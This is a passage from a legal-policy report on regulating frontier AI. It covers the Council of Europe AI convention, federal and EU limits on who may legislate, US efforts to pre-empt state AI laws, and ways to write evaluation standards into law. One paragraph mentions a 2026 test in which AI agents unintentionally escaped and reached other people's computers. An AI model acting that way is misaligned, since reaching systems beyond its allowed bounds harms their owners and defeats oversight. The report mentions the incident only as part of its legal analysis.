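Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. The national security exemption depends on the activity, so an intelligence agency that used a frontier model to find weaknesses in foreign networks could escape the convention's testing duty. On a natural reading, a company selling the same model to the public could not, even if the model was dangerous enough to worry the security services.

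The convention also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during such a test. A government could argue that the convention still covers an experiment with agents able to reach other people's computers, especially if those computers hold personal data. A company could answer that nobody intended the agents to get out. A treaty on frontier safety would need to specify whether it covers such experiments even when the escape is unintended.

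Each party must name an independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and resources, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can leave on three months' notice. Tightening the treaty would take much longer, since an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

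### One ratification, and what it changed

Of the convention's 21 signatories, only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026, according to Overheid.nl. The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the Council's 19 other members, 15 of which have signed. If the last of the four ratified on 15 January 2027, the three-month waiting period would end on 15 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

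The EU took 20 months to ratify the treaty after signing it, even though its main implementing law already existed. In June 2025 the European Commission asked member governments to approve the treaty, citing the AI Act as a law that already fully harmonised the EU's rules (*Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The draft decision also covered the declarations the EU would make on joining (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*). The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

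Ratification gave developers no new duties. The EU intends to meet its obligations concerning private companies through the AI Act, which already named regulators and set fines. Once the convention is in force, future EU lawmakers could still amend or replace the Act, but repealing it without an adequate replacement would breach the EU's duty to the other parties. The convention's requirements are so general that lawmakers could weaken the Act considerably without breaching the convention.

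Britain, which signed in 2024, could follow a similar path. The government would lay the treaty before Parliament, choose its approach to private companies and check whether existing laws on data protection, equality and human rights were enough. It might well conclude that it could ratify without a new AI statute, in which case ratification would bring the sample rule no closer to becoming British law.

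### Choosing a legal form for an AI agreement

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that tech leaders' warnings about AI call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Urgency is a reason to use agreements that need few approvals, but in the United States, the agreements a President can conclude fastest can also require the least of companies.

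An exchange of incident reports between governments is the easiest case. The President can agree to it alone, because sharing information with foreign states is ordinary diplomacy. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced after its September summit with China therefore needs no Senate vote for the governments to exchange reports. But requiring developers to hand over the reports takes an existing or new statute.

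Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has argued that the usual American categories are too rigid. He thinks lawyers should ask how much new legal obligation an agreement creates, how far Congress has supported it and whether its subject falls within the President's powers. An incident exchange does well on all three questions. An agreement to adopt the sample rule does badly, because it would place a large new duty on private companies and Congress has not approved one. Even under Koh's more flexible approach, if a President signed such an agreement alone, only Congress could fulfil it.

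A treaty with Senate consent would be harder to obtain and somewhat harder to abandon, although Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Approval by both houses of Congress would be the best American route for the full sample rule, since the same vote could grant the enforcement powers. All of these forms require a President willing to conclude an agreement. That is unlikely for now because President Trump has rejected global AI governance.

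Governments that want to act quickly could instead agree on the four paragraphs in a political declaration, and each could then pass them as a statute. They would not have to ratify a treaty or wait for it to enter into force, but any of them could later repeal its statute to attract developers without breaching a duty to the others.

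## Which level of government may act in federations and the European Union

Passing the four paragraphs as a statute is simplest in a country such as New Zealand, where one parliament can legislate on any subject. A federation's constitution divides that power between the national legislature and those of the states or provinces, so a government that signs an AI agreement may lack the power to enact it. The EU divides lawmaking between its own institutions and its 27 members, so there too, whether a measure can be enacted often depends on which legislature is acting.

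### What a treaty adds to a national parliament's powers

| Country | Leading authority | Does a treaty widen the national parliament's powers? | Likely basis for the sample rule without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | *Labour Conventions* case (1937) | No | Criminal law, or national trade |
| Australia | *Tasmanian Dam* case (1983) | Yes | Power over corporations |
| India | Article 253 of the constitution | Yes | Power over subjects the constitution does not list |
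| United States | *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) | Yes, though some judges dispute it | Interstate and foreign commerce |

In 1935 Canada ratified three international labour conventions, and the federal Parliament passed statutes on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to carry them out. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, struck down all three statutes because the constitution leaves most employment law to the provinces. Lord Atkin wrote that the federal government could not "merely by making promises to foreign countries, clothe itself with legislative authority" that the constitution denied it.

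Canada's federal government does not gain power over a provincial subject by signing a treaty on it. If it did, it could take over any provincial subject by finding a foreign partner willing to sign. But this rule means Canada can be bound by a treaty to enact a law that only its provinces can pass. Some treaties, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, deal with this problem through a federal clause, which lets a federal state limit its promise to what its central government can deliver.

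Parliament would therefore have to enact the sample rule under a power it already holds. It can prohibit dangerous conduct as criminal law and can regulate trade that affects the country as a whole. In 2021 the Supreme Court also upheld a federal carbon price, partly because one province's failure to act would harm the others. A province that let anyone release a dangerous model could likewise harm the others. A treaty would help show that the problem is national, but it would not be conclusive.

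Canada's federal government confirmed in its June 2026 strategy that it is not contemplating comprehensive AI legislation for now, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The law firm BLG (2026) says the government plans to use existing channels instead, such as privacy law, a larger role for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a certification scheme for trustworthy products.

Australia reached the opposite result from Canada. Tasmania wanted to build a hydroelectric dam in a wilderness on the World Heritage list, and the federal Parliament banned it to carry out the World Heritage Convention. The High Court upheld the core of the ban by four votes to three, because the national power over "external affairs" covers treaty duties even on subjects that the states otherwise control. The dissenting judges feared that the federal government could gain power over state matters by signing treaties,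 which the Privy Council had prevented in Canada. Later cases limited the power by requiring the statute to be a reasonable means of carrying out the treaty, so a treaty on testing frontier models would not support a law on chatbots in schools. The federal Parliament probably needs no treaty anyway, since it can legislate on foreign corporations and on Australian trading companies.

Article 253 of India's constitution is broader still. It lets Parliament legislate for the whole country to implement a treaty or a decision made at an international conference, even on subjects normally left to the states. Parliament cited the 1972 Stockholm conference, whose declaration was not a treaty, when it passed India's main environmental statute in 1986. It could plausibly rely on standards agreed at an AI summit in the same way.

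In the United States, federal courts held in the 1910s that Congress had no power to protect migratory birds. The government then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new statute to implement it. The Supreme Court upheld that statute in *Missouri v. Holland* by seven votes to two.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) raised doubts about how far this power goes. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, and federal prosecutors charged her under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices ruled in her favour. Six found that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover a local assault, so they did not reconsider *Missouri*. The other three would have ruled that the Constitution did not allow Congress to criminalise her conduct.

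Congress can avoid that dispute because AI developers sell their models across state and national borders, and its power over commerce easily covers such sales. But it cannot order state officials to run the scheme, so a federal agency would have to run it unless states volunteered.

### Whether California or New York can defy Washington

President Trump's rejection of global AI governance does not by itself displace state law, because it is a policy. American states have a general power to protect public safety and need no federal permission to use it. California or New York could therefore copy an international standard into a statute, subject to several limits in federal law.

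The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for other agreements with foreign powers. New York could not join an AI convention, but copying the convention's text into state law would not be an agreement with a foreign power. The law is less clear on practical cooperation. In 2014 California linked its carbon market with Quebec's, and the first Trump administration later sued. A federal trial judge ruled in 2020 that the link was not a treaty and did not need Congress's consent, partly because California remained free to change its own rules. If other courts agree, a state regulator could compare test methods with Britain's AI Security Institute on similar terms.

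A state law can also fail because it interferes with foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies bidding for state contracts if they did business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions, which the President could tighten or lift, and the Court reasoned that the state law weakened the President's bargaining position.

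California had ordered insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors with unpaid claims. The President, however, had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary fund. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that California's law had to give way, although the agreement with Germany did not mention state law.

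Both rulings rested on more than presidential disapproval, since *Crosby* involved an act of Congress and *Garamendi* involved agreements with foreign governments. A Californian version of the sample rule would also treat domestic and foreign developers alike. The talks with China could still create a conflict. If the two presidents agreed to share incident reports only through a confidential channel, and California required developers to publish theirs, the federal government would cite *Garamendi*. California would answer that the Court in *Medellín* later described such agreements as a narrow category for settling civil claims.

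Most public debate has concerned the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws burden that commerce too heavily. Bullock (2025) thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed, as he explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. He relies on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, most of them raised outside California. On his reading, a state law is generally safe from this challenge unless it deliberately favours local businesses.

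Opponents prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona order that would have made a grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state. Under *Pike*, an even-handed law still fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock replies that *Pike* itself treated safety laws differently, and that judges should not overrule a legislature's view of whether a safety law is worthwhile.

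His argument is strong for the laws he discusses, which mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It is weaker for the sample rule, which delays a release. If all 50 states required their own evaluator, a developer might need 50 evaluations of one model. Courts could still weigh that burden, because most of the justices in *Ross* were unwilling to abandon the *Pike* test. A state could reduce the risk by accepting an evaluation that another state or a foreign institute has already approved.

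### Washington's attempts to block state AI laws

Congress has the clearest power to block state laws. It can pre-empt them expressly, and a state law also fails if it conflicts with a valid federal one. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate; the federal law must regulate private parties or give them rights. Drafters can usually meet this condition by giving developers a right to operate free of certain state rules.

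Senator Ted Cruz tried to include a ban on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Roll Call, 2025). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans looked for another way to pass such a ban that November.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Bullock explains that an executive order only instructs federal officials, so it could not pre-empt any state law. The order directed the Justice Department to sue states and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. It also directed the communications regulator to start deciding whether to adopt a federal transparency standard that would displace state ones, and the consumer protection agency to argue in guidance that existing federal law overrides some state laws. A leaked draft had criticised California's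 SB 53 by name, but the final version named only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

Bullock expects the threat to federal grants to have the most effect. The order targets part of a $42.45 billion broadband programme, including an estimated $21 billion or more that states will not spend on building networks. California can afford to lose its share more easily than a poor rural state, so the threat may work best on states with few AI developers.

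The lawsuits so far have had little to do with frontier safety. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, claiming that the law compels discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered whether to suspend it. The state had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

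The department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI's case rests on free speech. A developer could try the same argument against a rule that delays a model's release, but the Minnesota ruling gives little idea whether it would work.

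Federal agencies have moved slowly. The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026), but it had still not appeared when Jenner & Block (2026) summarised the Colorado case that spring. In July the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules. The digital rights group EFF (2026) answered that the agency cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place. Even if the FTC is right, its argument concerns state laws that make companies alter truthful answers, which the sample rule does not do.

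Several members of Congress now want to combine pre-emption with a federal standard. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that included a duty of care for developers, according to Roll Call (2026). The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft released in June, would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The research group LawAI called the House draft the best federal attempt yet, but opposed passing it without narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

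The draft's sponsors and four other House members introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers and replace state rules on these subjects with one national standard, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

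None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. ABC News reported in June that states were still legislating (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, does not expect the change in control to end the mixture of state laws but thinks it could bring a federal standard.

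A single national standard would spare developers conflicting rules, and Kratsios argues that the current mix of rules favours large companies that can afford to comply. However, a weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws would leave the public less protected. It would also end the state experiments that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Congress could avoid much of this loss by setting a minimum and letting states go beyond it, though developers would still face different rules.

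### How far EU countries can go beyond the AI Act

EU members face a stricter limit than American states because the EU has already legislated. It adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to create a single market, in which a product that meets EU rules can be sold in every member country. The Act's opening recital says the Act prevents members from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. Lawyers call this full harmonisation, meaning the Act sets both the minimum and the maximum level of regulation.

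The EU's AI Act leaves some room for national rules. Member states may, for example, give workers more protection when employers use AI and set stricter limits on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. None of the exceptions plainly covers the release of general-purpose models, and only the European Commission may enforce the Act's rules for the developers of those models.

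The EU's founding treaties let a member state ask the Commission to approve a new, stricter national rule after the EU has harmonised the rules in that area. The state must show new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that country. This exception hardly applies to rules on frontier models that can help make a biological weapon, because such models are dangerous everywhere.

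National security remains the responsibility of each EU member state, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for that purpose. A government could therefore require its own tests before its intelligence service used a model. But it could not avoid the Act merely by calling a rule on public sales a security measure, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that invoking national security does not by itself exempt a country from EU law.

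### When the EU, its members or both must join a treaty

The EU's power to make treaties follows from its laws. In a 1971 case about lorry drivers' working conditions, the Court of Justice held that once the EU has adopted common rules, member states may no longer make treaties that affect those rules. The principle now appears in Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The AI Act's full harmonisation therefore mattered when the Commission proposed that the EU join the Council of Europe's AI convention.

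If a treaty goes beyond the EU's powers, the member states must join it too. An agreement on frontier models that also restricted their use by armed forces would probably need both the EU and its member states to join. Each state would then ratify it under its own constitution, which can involve regional parliaments. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, delayed the signing of a trade agreement between the EU and Canada by refusing its consent. Negotiators who want Europe to join quickly therefore have a reason to put civilian testing in one treaty and military use in another.

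Singapore's proposed UN convention would also need a provision letting regional organisations join, as the UN climate convention does, because the EU is not a state or a UN member. Without that provision, the EU's member states would have to join on its behalf, with its authorisation.

### The sample rule in Quebec, New York and the Netherlands

Quebec could probably pass the sample rule for models released in the province. Provinces control most contracts, consumer protection and local business, and can fine companies that break their laws. But the rule would have to look like product regulation, because only the federal Parliament can make criminal law, and a court might see a ban on weapon-making models as criminal law.

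Enforcement would be harder. When Quebec ordered internet providers to block unlicensed gambling sites, its courts struck down the order because telecommunications are a federal matter. Quebec could fine a developer that released an untested model, but for the same reason it probably could not make internet providers block the model. If Parliament passed a valid law that conflicted with Quebec's, the federal law would prevail.

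New York's legislature could also pass the rule now, replacing "this country" with "this state". The state already has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and no federal statute currently prevents it from adding an evaluation requirement. A developer could withhold a new model from New Yorkers while it waited for the results, but the state is such a large market that many would probably test before releasing the model anywhere in the country.

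Testing a model on nuclear weapons would still require the federal government's help, because federal law restricts access to much of the information about how such weapons work. An evaluator without federal clearance could not properly check the model's answers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its national standard would probably displace New York's rules on evaluation and incident reports.

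The Netherlands, although a sovereign state, has the least freedom of the three. A Dutch AI Safety Inspectorate that suspended releases and fined developers would add a condition not in the AI Act and do work that the Act reserves for the Commission. A developer could challenge the fine in a Dutch court, which would have to set aside the national rule if it conflicted with EU law. The Dutch government could not avoid the problem by ratifying a testing treaty on its own, because the treaty would affect the same EU rules.

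The Netherlands' realistic route is to persuade the Commission to propose an amendment to the AI Act. The amendment would need a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. This is slower than passing a Dutch statute, but the rule would apply to a market of about 450 million people, which a developer would find much harder to abandon than the Netherlands alone.

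## How a national law can adopt a standard without a treaty

A legislature that can pass the sample rule must also decide how much of it to write into the law and how much to leave in a document that someone else maintains. A reporting deadline takes one line, but a test for cyberattack capability may run to hundreds of pages. How the legislature drafts the law determines who can change the rule later and what a court would enforce.

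### Techniques for putting a standard into law

| Technique | Who can change the rule later | What a court would enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the text into a statute | The legislature | The statute's words, whatever later editions of the standard contain |
| Incorporation by reference | The lawmaker, if the law names one edition; the standards body, if the law covers later editions too | The standard, as if the law had reprinted it |
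| Presumption of conformity | The standards body, once a public authority accepts the new edition | The law's general requirement, with compliance presumed for anyone who followed the standard |
| Defence for those who follow a standard | The legislature, or the standards body if the defence covers later editions | The general duty, unless the developer proves that it followed the standard |
| Power given to a regulator | The regulator, within the statute's limits | The regulator's rule, if it stays within those limits |
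| Condition in a licence | The licensing authority | The condition, on pain of losing the licence |
| Condition in a public contract | Both parties, unless the contract lets one of them change it | The contract, through damages or termination |

Copying a standard into a statute lets the legislature change or drop any clause and lets everyone read the text for free. But correcting a mistake takes another vote, and ISO holds the copyright in its standards and sells them, so a parliament may need permission to reprint one. With incorporation by reference, the law cites the standard instead of reprinting it. One sentence can make a long manual binding, and a developer that ignores an instruction in it then breaks the law.

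A presumption of conformity leaves developers more choice. The EU has used this approach since 1985, when it began limiting its product directives to essential requirements and leaving the technical detail to expert standards bodies, as *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains. For example, EU law requires toys to be safe, and the European Commission asks the standards bodies to specify how to test for small parts that could choke a child. Once the Commission lists an edition of the resulting standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a toy meeting it is safe in the respects it covers. A manufacturer may prove safety in another way, usually at greater cost, and an authority may still show that a toy is dangerous. Under the sample rule, an evaluator who used a listed method would count as having tested properly, but one with a better method could use it instead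 and justify the choice. The EU's AI Act uses the same approach.

A law can give companies that follow a standard a defence if they are sued. Under a 2018 Ohio statute, a business sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as those from NIST or ISO. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version. A similar defence would encourage AI developers to follow a standard without compelling them to, but if the standard were weak, people harmed by a model might receive no compensation.

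When a legislature gives a regulator power to set the details, judges seldom replace the regulator's test with one they prefer, but they can strike down a rule that exceeds the statute or that the regulator made without the required consultation. Licences allow even finer control, because an authority can write a condition for one developer or one model, but the legislature must first pass a law that requires a licence.

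A government can often put the sample rule into its own purchasing contracts without a new law. The rule then binds only suppliers that choose to sell to the government, and a hospital harmed by a model the tax office bought would usually have no right to enforce it.

### Fixed and moving references

A law can incorporate one dated edition of a standard (a fixed reference) or the standard as its authors amend it over time (a moving reference). Fixed references go out of date even in slow-moving fields. In a 2026 American case about ten building standards incorporated into law, the publisher, ASTM, had already updated nine of them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v UpCodes Inc* (2026).

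An old test for steel may still be roughly right, but an old test for AI can fail in two ways. If the tasks have become easy, nearly every new model crosses the threshold and evaluators waste time on harmless ones. If the test doesn't let the model use tools that customers now give it, a dangerous model may pass. At the pace the UN's scientific panel cited, either could happen within months. A moving reference would bring an improved test into force on the day it was published.

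The objection to a law that automatically adopts new editions of a standard is that the standards committee would then be making domestic law. Voters cannot remove the members of an ISO committee, many of whom work for the industry concerned. A country could even vote against a new edition at ISO and still have its own companies bound by it immediately.

Courts took this objection seriously long before AI. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a statute that made electricians follow the National Electrical Code, which private experts revised regularly. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court rejected a law that let the larger coal producers, with the miners' agreement, set hours and wages for their competitors. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court warned in 1983 that when a legislature adopts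 another body's rules along with any future amendments, it may no longer be deciding the content of its own law.

These rulings allow private experts to contribute if a public body makes the final decision. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the projected costs, because the federal communications regulator decides what phone companies pay.

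For US federal agencies, Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits incorporation "to the edition of the publication that is approved", and future revisions "are not included". FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy* shows the same wording in January 2025. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, an agency must give the document's title, date and edition, tell readers that it is a requirement, and explain where they can examine and obtain copies. To adopt a later edition, the agency must amend its regulation and obtain approval again. Part 51 governs agencies' regulations, so it would not stop Congress from passing a statute that automatically adopts future editions, although the constitutional objection would remain.

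Other countries are more flexible. Australian regulations can normally adopt a private standard only as it stands on a given date, but Parliament can authorise automatic adoption of later versions in a particular statute. Since 2015, Canada has let federal regulators choose between a fixed version and one that updates automatically. They must ensure the document is accessible, and a court cannot convict someone for breaching a document that was not accessible. These safeguards address the complaint about secret law better than the complaint about unelected lawmakers.

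The EU's presumption of conformity is a compromise in which the Commission lists dated editions of standards, so a revision has no legal effect until a public authority accepts it. Medzmariashvili's *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards?* analyses an opinion in which an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice called this a "controlled" delegation of lawmaking. The control is weaker if outsiders cannot see how experts wrote the standard. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

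### Free access to standards that have legal force

A person who must obey a law, or who wants to check that a company obeys it, needs to be able to read it. But standards bodies pay for much of their work by selling copies of their standards. Courts in Europe and the United States have handled this conflict differently.

The European cases began with a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. Its floors and ceilings cracked because the crushed stone that James Elliott Construction had bought from Irish Asphalt contained a mineral that swells. The two companies disagreed about whether the stone met a European standard. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. Cuccuru's *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* points out that the ruling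 brought these standards under the Court's authority even though private bodies write them and nobody has to follow them.

The judges also limited the effect of the presumption. National law determines whether a standard adds an unwritten term to a private sales contract, as EU Law Radar explains. A developer whose model met a harmonised standard could therefore still lose a contract claim brought by a customer.

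If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to see it. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower EU court agreed, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). The Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024, holding that an overriding public interest required disclosure because the standards had legal effects, as IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024) reports. The Court did not decide whether copyright protected the texts.

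In April 2026 the Court applied similar reasoning to international standards. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the ISO method takes too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. The Court had ruled in 2022 that the unpublished method bound manufacturers but not the general public, according to Debrecen Sun's *Filter cigarettes*. In *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), it held that access to such standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must pay for that access, according to the Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). But the foundation had seen the standards, so it could not insist on a different method.

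Similarly, a campaign group that thought an official AI test underestimated hacking ability could have a right to read the test's method but would have to persuade lawmakers to change it.

Standards bodies have made few concessions on copyright and free access. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the cigarette judgment and stressed that it did not affect copyright. KAN's *The end of the "paywall" for standards?* reports that 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards in early 2026 were harmonised, and that Germany's standards body, DIN, offered 446 of those 3,614 free of charge. ISO and the IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 over its handling of requests for their standards, arguing that it should have consulted them (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025).

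Their concern about money is reasonable. *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the 2024 judgment, predicts profound consequences for organisations that rely on selling standards. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) reports in *Common Specifications* that copyright restrictions have already kept some international standards from reaching the Commission. Free access could therefore leave European law further from global standards unless governments replace the lost income.

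In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would create free repositories of standards developed under EU law and clarify when the Commission can fall back on its own specifications. Parliament and member governments still have to approve it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technology among the reasons for replacing the present rules. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission expects the reform to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. Four years would still be far too long for a hacking test.

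American courts have instead asked whether private groups may publish standards without permission. Public.Resource.Org posted hundreds of standards that had been incorporated into law online, and ASTM and other publishers sued it in 2013. In September 2023 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that posting incorporated standards for free was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court suggested that it might have decided differently if a for-profit company had posted them, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog. The standards' legal force also mattered, because a lower court had found that posting standards that were not part of the law was not fair use, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Publishing technical standards incorporated by reference in the law*.

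UpCodes, a for-profit company that publishes building codes, put ASTM's standards online, and in April 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, refused to order their removal while the case continued. The court thought UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use argument, but this was not a final ruling. The Mass Law Blog argues that the 2023 court underestimated the economic harm to standards bodies. Neither American court required the government to supply free copies, so free access still depends on someone being willing to publish the standards.

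If evaluators publish the hacking tasks they use to test AI models, developers can train models on them, a problem that tests for toys and cigarettes do not have. A law could require evaluators to publish their method but let them keep the tasks secret, much as Canada's institute recommends for cyber datasets. European courts have not yet decided whether this would satisfy the requirement of free access.

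### One revision under three versions of the sample rule

Suppose an international body publishes a Frontier Evaluation Standard on 1 March 2027. Under the standard, a tester screens a model for cyberattack capability by giving it one attempt at each of 400 hacking tasks. A country could incorporate this test, with an illustrative pass mark, into paragraph (2) of the sample rule in several ways.

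Copied text:

> The tester must give the model one attempt at each of 400 unseen hacking tasks. A model that solves more than 20% of them crosses the threshold.

Fixed reference:

> The tester must follow the Frontier Evaluation Standard, first edition, 1 March 2027. A model that solves more than 20% of the tasks crosses the threshold.

Regulator's power:

> The authority may make regulations on how to test for the capability in paragraph (2)(b) and what score shows that the capability is present. It must consult for 30 days, name the edition of any standard it adopts, and make the text free to read. The regulations take effect after 40 days unless parliament rejects them.

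On 1 September the international body publishes a second edition. It gives models ten attempts at each task, because real attackers can try again. A developer's model, planned for release in December, has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. It would score about 10% under the first edition and 65% under the second.

Under the copied text, the model stays below the threshold, so the developer can release it without an independent evaluation. The authority cannot demand ten attempts, and a court would enforce the statute as written. The new edition has no effect until parliament amends the statute.

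The fixed reference produces the same outcome in December, although the amendment would be shorter. Parliament could replace "first edition" with "second edition" and change the date. This would also change what the 20% mark means. A model with a 20% chance of success at each attempt would score about 89% under the second edition (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), so if Parliament kept the mark at 20%, the law would cover much weaker models than before. With a moving reference, the same change would have taken effect on 1 September without a vote by anyone in the country.

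Parliament could not fix the problem with a formula either, because the figures of 65% and 89% assume that every task is equally hard for the model. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest would score 10% under both editions. Somebody has to run both tests on real models before choosing a new mark.

With the regulator's power, the authority can do that work during September while it consults. If it makes the regulations on 15 October and parliament does not reject them, they take effect on 24 November. If the authority sets the mark at 50%, the model crosses the threshold, and the developer needs an independent evaluation before its December release. If the developer sues, a judge can check whether the authority consulted, named the edition and had good reasons for the mark.

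Of the three versions, only this one catches the model, but it depends on an authority with enough staff to compare the editions and enough independence to resist pressure from developers. An authority that lacked either might leave the first edition in place for years.

### Which technique suits which duty

The statute should describe the capability threshold in words, as paragraph (2) of the sample rule does. How much danger to accept before requiring an evaluation is a political choice, and a description such as "a damaging cyberattack without human direction" will not go out of date when a new test appears. The score that shows this capability means little apart from a particular test, so the regulator should set it together with the method, and parliament should be able to reject it. The cigarette directive similarly puts limits in the law and relies on ISO standards for measurement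 methods, but measuring tar, unlike testing AI, does not require new tasks every few months.

For test methods, the best technique is to let a regulator adopt dated editions of the standard and combine this with a presumption of conformity. The regulator can act within weeks, reject a bad revision and give developers time to adjust, which a moving reference alone does not allow. The presumption lets an evaluator use a better method before the regulator adopts it. If a constitution forbids broad delegation, the statute can narrow the power by stating which capabilities the tests must measure.

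Copying a standard's text into the law works well for reporting duties. A developer's staff may have only 24 hours to report an incident, so they need to find the duty, the deadline and the definition in one place. These provisions are short, and AI progress does not make a deadline obsolete the way it does a hacking task. Because fines depend on these provisions, it is also more important that elected lawmakers choose the wording.

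The reporting form is a better candidate for a moving reference. If several countries agreed to add a field for the model's version number, laws that referred to the current form would let them all start collecting it at the same time. Each statute would have to define which incidents developers must report, so that changes to the form could not expand that duty.

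## What existing AI laws take from international standards

Many governments have written AI duties into law without waiting for an AI treaty to enter into force. In November 2026, Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of digital policy changes, compared 84 AI laws and regulations from 19 jurisdictions with nine international frameworks. The laws contain 935 requirements, an average of about 11 each.

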